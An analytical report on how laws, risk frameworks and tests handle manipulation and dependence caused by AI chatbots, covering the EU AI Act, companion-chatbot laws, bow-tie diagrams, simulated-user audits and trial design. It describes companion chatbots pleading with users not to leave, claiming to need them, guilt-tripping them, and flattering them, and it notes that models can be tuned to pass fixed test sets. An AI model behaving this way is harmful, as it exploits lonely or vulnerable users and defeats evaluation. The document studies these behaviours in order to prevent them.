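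This definition fits election interference much better than Martin's case, because his app has no strategy and he makes no decisions for anyone else. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health. A developer could therefore list widespread dependence as one of these risks, but the code does not require it to.

For each of the four named risks, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. But each company chooses its own tiers, and OpenAI's published framework has none for manipulation. This appears inconsistent with the code, although the company may have told the Commission more than it has published.

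### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. Both laws define these products partly by their ability to sustain a relationship with the user, and neither applies to ordinary customer-service bots.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day.

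California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

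An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating dependence by requiring companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage people to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The remaining rules are much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a reminder appears after three hours but would struggle to say which features encourage too much use.

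The three-hour reminder is a clear rule, but it depends on the length of a single session. Someone who talks for two hours every evening never triggers it, while someone who spends one Sunday in a four-hour role play does. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, most participants used ChatGPT for little more than 140 minutes in total. The reminder will therefore affect few people on any given day, and they may not be the ones who have tried to cut down and failed.

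The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "human-like interactive" AI services in December 2025, and the final version reportedly took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited companies from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and display a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

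As drafted, these are the only rules discussed here that require companies to look for dependence itself in adults, so Martin's app might have to check for it. But the draft did not specify how dependent a user must be before the company steps in, and looking for dependence means analysing private conversations. A company that can measure how attached each user is could also use that information to sell them things, much as Elena's app did.

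### Headings in public risk frameworks

Public frameworks named these effects before most laws did. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Under the first, human agency and oversight, the group warns of manipulation, deception, and "herding and conditioning". Under a separate requirement on social and environmental wellbeing, it notes that AI systems can affect people's relationships and attachments. The group's 2020 checklist for developers includes questions about whether their system could encourage attachment, addictive behaviour or over-reliance, or cause workers to lose skills. These questions cover nearly every effect in this field, but the checklist has no pass mark, so a developer can answer yes to all of them without failing.

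NIST's profile for generative AI, published in 2024 as a companion to its main framework, has 12 categories of risk. One of them, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias, over-reliance and "emotional entanglement" with a system. This is a clear improvement on the main framework, whose seven characteristics of trustworthy AI didn't obviously cover complaints about dependence. The profile suggests actions for each risk but leaves organisations to decide how much entanglement is acceptable.

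The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks without giving instructions for handling them. It draws on 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 types, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Two of the types come under "human-computer interaction": over-reliance and unsafe use, and loss of human agency and autonomy.

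The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on "risks to human autonomy", which it lists among systemic risks alongside effects on the labour market. Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The report is meant to inform policymakers and doesn't make specific recommendations or set tests.

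| Framework | Closest heading to dependence and over-reliance | Where it puts manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Human agency and oversight | The same heading |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | Human-AI configuration | Mainly information integrity, as disinformation |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | Malicious use, and dangerous capabilities |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | Risks to human autonomy | Malicious use |

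The three more recent frameworks all separate manipulation from dependence, as the AI companies do. If a companion chatbot kept users dependent by making them feel guilty about leaving, an assessor following these categories could examine the guilt-tripping as manipulation and the time users lost as dependence, without connecting the two.

### How experts rank over-reliance

Frameworks that list many risks rarely rank them by importance. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts which of the MIT repository's 24 types of risk matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read each other's responses and can revise their own over several rounds.

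Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by expected severity over the next five years, but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

Different people answered the two questions, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, whereas everyone chose from the full list of concerns. Specialists may consider over-reliance fairly mild, while outsiders worry about it because they see it every day. Alternatively, the severity scale may not have captured respondents' concerns. Its top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues mention both explanations, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between them.

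The ranking is more useful than the probabilities. Even assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of reaching the top level by 2030. For over-reliance, that means at least a 5% chance of a disaster on the scale of a million deaths, or the equivalent, within five years. That seems high, and the researchers caution that the numbers are summaries of beliefs and may be inflated by bias.

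The ranking has no separate entry for manipulation. Persuasion and manipulation fall under "dangerous capabilities", which shared the highest average severity but also includes weapons development and cyberattacks. Readers can therefore infer little about how the experts would have rated manipulation alone. They also cannot use the study to compare manipulation with over-reliance, although a regulator with a limited budget might well want to.

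The experts agreed more about who should act. Across nearly all the risks, they held developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible. They gave users at most moderate responsibility, while considering them among the most vulnerable. This counts against trying to prevent over-reliance only by warning users to check the output.

### Sweden's proposal for a new category

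Sweden's National Board of Trade, a government agency known in Swedish as Kommerskollegium, has proposed that the EU recognise a broader category. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) argues that EU law looks for identifiable harm to individuals and so misses effects that are small for each person but large for society. It describes three types:

- **Informational risks** affect which information people can find and trust.
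- **Cognitive risks** change how people interpret information over the long term.
- **Behavioural risks** change what people choose and do, for instance through design that makes them dependent.

Suppose a popular chatbot leads each of 100 million users to spend half an evening less with friends each week, the same loss as in the invented example of the students. No user has much to complain about, and many would not notice, but together they lose 50 million evenings a week. Šucha's argument about pollution concerned one person exposed to many systems, whereas the Swedish argument concerns many people exposed to one. Both arguments imply that checking each product for harm to each user will miss some harms.

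Kommerskollegium examines how existing EU laws would treat the gradual erosion of people's judgement. Article 5 of the AI Act requires both a manipulative technique and significant harm. EU product safety law covers mental health, but in practice only when the harm is concrete, immediate and traceable to the product. The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering this erosion, because it requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to mental wellbeing, and bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate. But if the content is legal, the Act sets no enforceable threshold at which the erosion requires action.

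This diagnosis is convincing, but the evidence behind it is weaker for chatbots than for social media. The agency relies on studies such as a 2012 experiment on political mobilisation with 61 million people, a decade before ChatGPT. It concedes that researchers still dispute how large and harmful filter bubbles are. It also assumes that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, which is no longer true of companion apps that remember personal details such as a user's divorce. This mistake may lead the agency to underestimate the behavioural risks of chatbots and overestimate how far they push everyone in the same direction.

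Kommerskollegium proposes a new category but does not ask for new legislation. It wants the EU to spell out how behavioural influence counts under the Digital Services Act, apply Article 5 consistently, and give authorities better access to data and more capacity to assess effects. It compares AI with medicines and food additives, which companies must assess before sale and monitor afterwards. Medicines regulators know which side effects to count, but the agency does not suggest an equivalent measure for AI.

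Fearnley and colleagues left systemic harm out of "safety" because assessors cannot measure it well. The Swedish agency takes the opposite approach and treats the same difficulty as a reason to build better assessment tools. Both could be right if a company tests for harm to its users and a public authority tracks the total harm.

### The UK government's toolkit for the workplace

Most of these instruments concern consumers, but *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK government's Government Communications, concerns staff who use AI at work. Government Communications developed it while introducing Assist, a generative AI tool used in more than 200 government organisations. The toolkit uses "hidden" risks to mean unintended consequences that people tend to overlook until they cause a serious problem.

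In one of the toolkit's invented examples, an employer automates all of Marco's easy tasks so that he can concentrate on difficult ones. The easy tasks had given him rest. Without them he becomes exhausted and less productive, and nobody connects this with the AI. Testing the tool's outputs would not reveal the problem, because the outputs are fine.

The toolkit sorts hidden risks into six categories, one of which is "human connection and technological overreliance". Each has a list of questions for the team that introduces a tool. One question is whether using the tool could create dependence or erode skills that people still need, for example if it became too expensive or an attack took it offline. This is close to the test for when losing a skill matters, since both depend on whether the tool can fail and whether a person must then step in. The suggested precautions include planning for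 work without AI and keeping a record of critical skills. The plans are probably more useful, since a written record would not keep anyone in practice.

Government Communications also explains how to make the questions part of routine work. The Assist team listed over 100 risks, scored each for likelihood and severity, and selected 33 as priorities. It assigned each risk category to a named member of staff and met for 45 minutes every fortnight to review them. This is more ownership, procedure and monitoring than most of the larger frameworks offer. The toolkit lets each team decide what score is unacceptable and does not say when to withdraw a tool.

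The toolkit's measures can also miss dependence on AI. It treats low adoption as a risk, and the Assist team used login rates as one of its indicators, so an official who can no longer write a paragraph without Assist would improve the figures by logging in every day. The team also surveyed staff about how they used the tool, but people may not notice that a skill has weakened until they need it. A short yearly writing task without AI would be more informative.

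### What counts as a failure

The instruments differ most in what would count as failing.

| Instrument | Effect it addresses | Test or threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and exploitation | Significant harm, judged case by case | Ban and fines |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale manipulation | Tiers that each developer sets | Developer must judge the risk acceptable to proceed |
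| New York and California laws | Suicidal crises and, indirectly, long sessions | Crisis procedure, three-hour reminder | Penalties or damages |
| China's draft rules | Dependence | Two-hour reminder; no set level of dependence | Company must step in |
| 2019 EU guidelines and NIST's profile | Over-reliance, attachment and others | None | None |
| UK toolkit | Over-reliance and lost skills at work | Scores that each team sets | Team decides |

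The only fixed numbers in the table are the two-hour and three-hour limits, which measure time rather than harm. The instrument with the heaviest penalty sets no numerical threshold. This is understandable, since a fixed figure for "significant harm" would encourage companies to stay just below it and would hold for children and adults alike. But without a threshold, a developer can't run a test before release to determine whether its companion app is legal.

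Lawmakers can be more precise, as a recent amendment to the same article shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company breaks the new rule if it offers a system intended to generate such material, or if it offers one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

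The word "reproducible" makes this a test of the system's outputs. An inspector can enter a prompt, check whether the image appears, and repeat the test after the company installs a filter. Lawmakers could write the rule this way because the image is itself the abuse, so nobody has to show what a viewer did after seeing it. The same kind of test would not reveal a problem with Martin's app, because an inspector who used it for an afternoon would find only a friendly chatbot.

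## How a behavioural category could be placed, tested and enforced

An inspector who followed an app's users for months, as well as reading its replies, might find effects that a single afternoon's inspection would miss. A company is unlikely to pay for that work unless someone is responsible for it, and who is responsible depends on where the company's framework places behavioural effects.

### Four placements

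Behavioural effects could be a separate category beside accuracy, bias and security, or they could be part of safety. A company could instead ask, under every existing category, how the system changes what users do, or it could give manipulation, dependence and habit change an entry each. The list by Gabriel and colleagues, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository, is close to this last option.

| Placement | What it would catch | Who would be responsible | What it would duplicate |
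|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | Elena's debt, Martin's missed choir and a programmer's lost skills | One team | Accuracy checks on false claims, such as Elena's deadline |
| Part of safety | Effects that cause illness, injury or distress, but probably not Martin's or the programmer's | Safety staff, who also handle cyberattacks and weapons | Little |
| A question under every category | Effects of errors, unequal treatment and attacks, but not dependence on an accurate, fair and secure chatbot | Every team for its own part, and nobody for the whole | User studies, which several teams would run |
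| Separate entries | Whatever has an entry, though not always combinations, such as guilt-tripping that keeps a user dependent | A different person for each entry | Trials, since each entry needs a comparison group and months of follow-up |

Economides and colleagues argue for something close to a separate category, a layer of testing for psychological effects before release.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* gives some idea of what happens when everyone shares responsibility for a question. Its framework lists 119 measures under the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group, and those that concern behavioural effects are spread across several headings. Manipulation comes under human agency, the protection of vulnerable users under safety, and sycophancy, over-reliance and lost skills under wellbeing. In eleven pilot sessions, participants with a legal background went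 quickly to privacy and discrimination, many engineers began with technical robustness, and policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and wellbeing. No group usually started with human agency, the heading that covers manipulation. These observations were informal, but they suggest that people may leave a shared question until last.

A combination looks better than any of the four alone. One team would measure behavioural effects, using separate definitions and thresholds for manipulation, dependence and habit change, and would report to whoever can stop a release on safety grounds. The team would sometimes log a fault that the accuracy staff had also logged, which would waste a little time. A school-software company with five employees could not afford such a team, so the shared question may be the realistic choice there.

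### Drawing the hazard as a bow-tie

The team then has to turn "users may become dependent" into something it can act on. One common tool is the bow-tie diagram, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the methods for assessing general-purpose AI. As Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe it in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, assessors write an undesired event in the middle of the page, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. They then add preventive controls between each cause and the event, to stop the event from happening, and reactive controls between the event and each consequence, to limit the damage.

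Fearnley and colleagues, who want safety to include psychological harm, sketch a bow-tie diagram for toxic output from a chatbot. One cause is that developers monitor the system too little, and a preventive control is more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad replies. The consequences are minor and major psychological harms, and a reactive control is a limit on how much a user can interact with the system. This limit reduces the number of abusive replies a user can receive, but it is a rather weak control because it doesn't help someone already upset by a single reply. Fuller versions of the diagram also include escalation factors, which are conditions that could make a control fail.

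Dependence builds up over time, unlike a toxic reply, so assessors have to decide when it has occurred. One workable threshold for the middle of the diagram is the point at which a user has tried and failed to cut down, and chatbot use is crowding out relationships, duties or sleep.

Users' accounts in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suggest several causes. Companions said they needed their users, called the relationship irreplaceable, or claimed that family and friends would not understand. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that people who had grown used to a companion's affection could be hurt when its behaviour changed.

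The left half of a bow-tie for dependence might look like this:

| Cause | Preventive control | What could defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| The companion claims to need the user | Train the model not to, and test what it writes when users try to leave | Such messages bring users back, so the company is reluctant to lose them |
| It presents itself as the only one who understands | Train it to support the user's other relationships | The user moves to a more possessive app |
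| Training rewards long or frequent sessions | Remove time spent from the training reward | Users' ratings still favour flattery |
| The user is lonely after a move | Ask new users what they want, and help those who want to meet people | The user only wants company tonight |

The right half covers what happens once the user is dependent:

| Consequence | Reactive control | What could defeat the control |
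|---|---|---|
| Fewer meetings with people | Offer help with making plans | The user ignores it |
| Lost sleep and missed work | Let users set a closing time that they cannot cancel on the spot | The user opens another app |
| Distress when the company changes the companion | Give notice and change it gradually | An urgent fault leaves no time |

Each of these proposed controls would need evidence that it works. Among the causes, the companion's manner has the best experimental support, because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's warmth and found that it affected attachment.

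The bow-tie diagram also cannot show a loop, because it runs from left to right. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which people turned to AI companions out of loneliness, and continued use could then isolate them further and make the loneliness worse. Loneliness therefore belongs on both sides of the diagram, as a cause and a consequence. Koessler and Schuett warn that the bow-tie technique is prone to over-simplification and often only records what people already know.

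In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers drew a bow-tie diagram for a risk they had tried to reduce in their own AI agents, and the interviewer asked what trade-offs each preventive control had required. A company that added this question to the tables above would have to write down how much use and income it expected to lose.

### Scripted conversations and simulated users

Testing can begin with inexpensive scripted tests and move on to realistic methods. In a scripted test, every model receives the same prepared messages and a grader scores the replies, much as in OpenAI's test of emotional reliance. These tests are quick and easy to repeat, but a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a fixed set of messages.

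Many tests also stop after a single reply, which matters even for ordinary tasks. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cite a study in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by about 39% on average when users spread their instructions over several messages.

The next stage replaces the script with a second language model that plays the user and reacts to what the chatbot writes. In the most thorough published example, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things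 a user might want, such as reassurance, approval for a risky plan or closeness to the chatbot. They tested each profile with each chatbot three times, for up to ten turns, and another model scored the chatbot's conduct from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots showed concerning behaviour most often with simulated users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. It increased earlier and more steeply when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify an extreme state of mind. The chatbots showed much less of this behaviour with simulated users who had no vulnerability, even when those users wanted the same things. A test that used only healthy, average users would therefore have made the chatbots look safer than they were.

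Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, although xAI's did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 (lower is better), ahead of GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Anthropic's models had played the user and judged the replies, the researchers retested Claude with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. The researchers also found that models tend to judge their own replies leniently, which is a good reason not to let a developer's model grade itself.

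The researchers behind the audit also looked for patterns across 13 kinds of risk. One general factor explained 62% of the variation, which supports having a single team handle them all. The next factor, at 9%, separated relational problems such as dependence and constant reassurance from stigma and overt harm to others. A chatbot could therefore improve its overall score while getting worse on dependence, and the researchers warn that adding empathy to reduce one kind of harm may have that effect.

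They also tested a remedy in 482 conversations by replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. Over the next five replies, scores were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in unaltered copies of the conversations. The improvement lasted but was small.

It is less clear how far to trust the scores. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41, so the judge agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. None of the ten doctors who described their field was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer and colleagues seem to overstate their results by presenting them as a lower bound on the risk, because the simulated users had instructions to make the chatbots fail,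 which few real users try to do. The researchers also tested the models without the memory and safeguards of the finished products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models.

ImpactBench, from October 2026, is much broader. Its 809 measures include learning, finance and relationships as well as mental health, and it tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, half with teenage users and half with adults. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. Expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

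ImpactBench measures what models do, not their impact on humans, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that someone still has to connect the two. Each conversation lasts only six turns, so the benchmark does not cover prolonged use like Martin's six months of evenings with his companion.

Simulation is most useful where a trial would be unethical. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on reported cases of addiction, psychosis and suicide, and follows each simulated user from early warning signs to an acute crisis.

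### An index of vulnerability

Asif and colleagues went a step further and measured people. Their October 2026 experiment, in which 120 participants read neutral and manipulative replies, combined three reactions into a "behavioral vulnerability index":

**Index = α<sub>1</sub> × compliance + α<sub>2</sub> × (1 − trust calibration) + α<sub>3</sub> × emotional reactivity**

Each α is a weight. The researchers wrote manipulative replies at three strengths, and the table gives the average index for each.

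| Kind of reply | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Emotional urgency | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| "Most people agree" | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Appeal to the common good | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Neutral | 0.22 | | |

The steady rise from left to right is the study's best evidence that the wording caused the reactions. Even neutral replies scored 0.22 on the index, so a pass mark would have to be based on the difference from a neutral reply rather than the index itself.

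The index has serious problems as a measure for regulators, though. The paper does not give the weights, which can change the result. If someone scores 0.5 for compliance, 0.6 for trust calibration and 0.2 for emotion, the index is 0.37 with equal weights, but 0.42 if compliance counts for 60% and the others for 20% each. Regulators also cannot tell from a combined score which reaction changed, and a reader who is upset by an alarming message is in a different position from one who obeys it.

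The trust component is also confusing. The paper describes it as the change in participants' trust in AI from before to after. On a literal reading, someone who came away trusting the AI more would count as less vulnerable, which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers intended.

Some of the statistics in Asif and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. The paper reports a correlation of 0.71 between the strength of the manipulation and the index, and later one of 0.90 for what appears to be the same relationship. Strength would account for about half of the variation in the index at the lower figure and about four-fifths at the higher. The paper does not explain the difference, but one figure may come from individual scores and the other from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly. It also reports that the kind of reply explained 41% of the relevant variation (a partial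 eta squared of 0.41), whereas the published test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies about 19%.

The experiment is a reasonable template for what to record, including follow-ups after a day and a week. Nobody should block or approve a product based on this index yet.

### How many people a trial needs

A randomised trial can show whether a product changes its users' lives, provided it is large enough. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

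**People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five.

A company that wants to detect a change in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations would need roughly 1,600 people per group, according to the formula (2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568). The companion trial by Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people in total, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 but not one of 0.1. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, participants in that trial who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Testing whether a product affects such people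 differently from others takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Participants also drop out. When Zhang and colleagues contacted Character.AI users again after about a year, only 37.1% answered. A trial that lost people at that rate would have to start with about 4,200 per group. Those who leave may differ from those who stay, for instance if the most dependent users are the least willing to fill in a questionnaire. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so a trial has to keep following people after they stop using the product.

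Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring each person several times or by adjusting for starting scores. If starting and final loneliness scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves that number. Researchers can also recruit more of the people most likely to be affected. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more socially drawn to it, became more dependent.

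These methods don't help much with rare outcomes. If a new version raised the share of dependent users from 0.15% to 0.25%, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group to detect the increase. A university could not realistically run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do so by giving the new version to a random half of them first. The company would still have to survey a sample of both halves about their lives, because its logs record only what users do in the app.

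### Monitoring after release

After release, a company can search conversations for signs of dependence, but most of the people it flags will probably not be dependent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. If that share of users were dependent, and a detector caught 95% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99% of the others (its specificity), about one in eight flagged users would be dependent.

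| Per million users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 dependent | 1,425 | 75 |
| 998,500 not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Of 11,410 flags, 1,425 are correct, or about one in eight. A second check with the same accuracy would raise that share to 93%, but only if the two checks' errors were unrelated. If both wrongly flag an affectionate writing style as dependence, the second adds little.

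The actions a company may take on a flag depend on this figure. Suggesting a break to eight people when only one needs it does little harm. But telling a teenager's parents or closing an account on the same evidence would be wrong seven times out of eight.

OpenAI has been working on ways for ChatGPT to recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that only become clear over time, but this work has so far not covered dependence. The company has also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

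It is not obvious what a detector should look for. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI with existing measures of it and found a mismatch, particularly with time-based measures. A limit on hours, for example, could miss someone who spends 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot to make every decision.

### Setting a threshold

A company could pass a product if its trial finds no significant harm. That rule rewards bad trials, since a smaller trial is less likely to detect harm.

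A better rule requires the company to show that any harm is smaller than a stated limit. Suppose the limit is a rise in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations, and two trials both find no change. With 183 participants in total, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.29 to 0.29, so a rise above the limit would remain possible and the product would fail. With 1,568 people per group, it would run from −0.07 to 0.07, and the product would pass. This gives the company a reason to pay for the larger trial.

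No statistical method can set the limit, because people judge harm by different standards and Martin might not accept anyone else's. The company should at least publish the limit before the results come in. It also needs separate limits for groups such as teenagers.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* offers a concrete list of measures to start from, shortened here, with at least one for each part of a working category.

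| Part of the category | Measures in the framework | What the company must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write criteria that separate legitimate influence from manipulation; state when users should check the AI's output | When heavy use becomes dependence |
| Test | Include psychological and behavioural influence in risk analysis; reassess patterns of reliance as the system grows | Who serves as the comparison group, and for how long |
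| Responsible person | Assign someone to monitor signs of harm and respond; keep the assignment through updates and staff changes | Whether that person can stop a release |
| Threshold | Set levels in advance that trigger an automatic response, human review or shutdown | The levels |
| Consequence | Correct, redesign or restrict manipulative features; turn audit findings into design changes | How quickly |

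Other measures concern the product's design. The system should avoid sycophancy, contradict the user when appropriate, and not penalise people for rejecting its suggestions. If it detects signs of excessive emotional dependence, it should activate safeguards.

The list is a training aid, and its creators tell people to adapt it. Some of it fits dependence badly. One measure moves from warnings to a ban, which makes sense for someone who seeks prohibited content but would punish a dependent person for being dependent. Another has the company identify vulnerable users from their behaviour over many sessions. That would help protect them, but it requires a file on each user's weaknesses, which an app like Elena's could use to choose the best evening for a sales message. The company should keep this information away from its marketing staff and delete it after a short time.

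### Who holds the data, and who profits

Developers have the conversation logs and decide who gets which version of a product, but they usually do not know whether a user has stopped seeing friends or failed an exam. Schools, doctors and the users themselves may know that, but cannot see the logs. Outside researchers often have neither the logs nor this knowledge, which is partly why simulated users appeal to them. Simulated users have no privacy to protect, so Weilnhammer and colleagues could publish all their transcripts.

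To study real users, independent researchers could link volunteers' logs to regular surveys, with their permission. The competency framework also calls for independent audits of safety policies and for published, anonymised statistics on significant risks. These statistics would be hard to compare if every company used its own detector, so the auditor should use the same detector for every company.

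Companies have a financial reason not to look too closely at how their systems affect users' behaviour. Fearnley and colleagues describe how designers can use what a system learns about people's emotions to keep them engaged and so increase revenue. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes OpenAI as caught between its users' psychological safety and intense pressure to grow and to turn users into paying customers. One of the competency framework's exercises illustrates this conflict with a fictional family companion, NeverAlone, whose use rises by 42% when it avoids disagreeing with people, a result most product teams would welcome if they saw nothing else.

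The conflict of interest varies by company. An app that shows advertisements earns more from each extra hour of use. An app that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the extra computing, but still gains if attached users are less likely to cancel. In either case, people whose bonuses depend on usage should not decide whether a product has passed. Fearnley and colleagues suggest algorithms that put measures of psychological safety ahead of engagement. A company could apply the same priority to its staff by giving no one credit for a rise in use until the trial results are in.

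### After a failure

If a product fails a test before release, the company can delay it, change the feature responsible and test again. The retest should use new conversations, because the model may have learned the old ones.

A product that fails after release is harder to deal with, because some users will already be attached to it. Closing it at once could cause the distress that Do and colleagues observed after companies changed or withdrew companions. The company can often fix a narrow fault without closing the product. If an app sends pleading messages when people try to leave, the company can remove them within days and leave the rest of the companion unchanged.

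If the whole product is at fault, the company could stop accepting new users while it works on a replacement. This would protect people who have not yet become attached and give existing users time to prepare for the change. The company would also lose money every day, so it would be unlikely to delay the replacement. A regulator would probably have to impose the freeze, since few companies would choose it.
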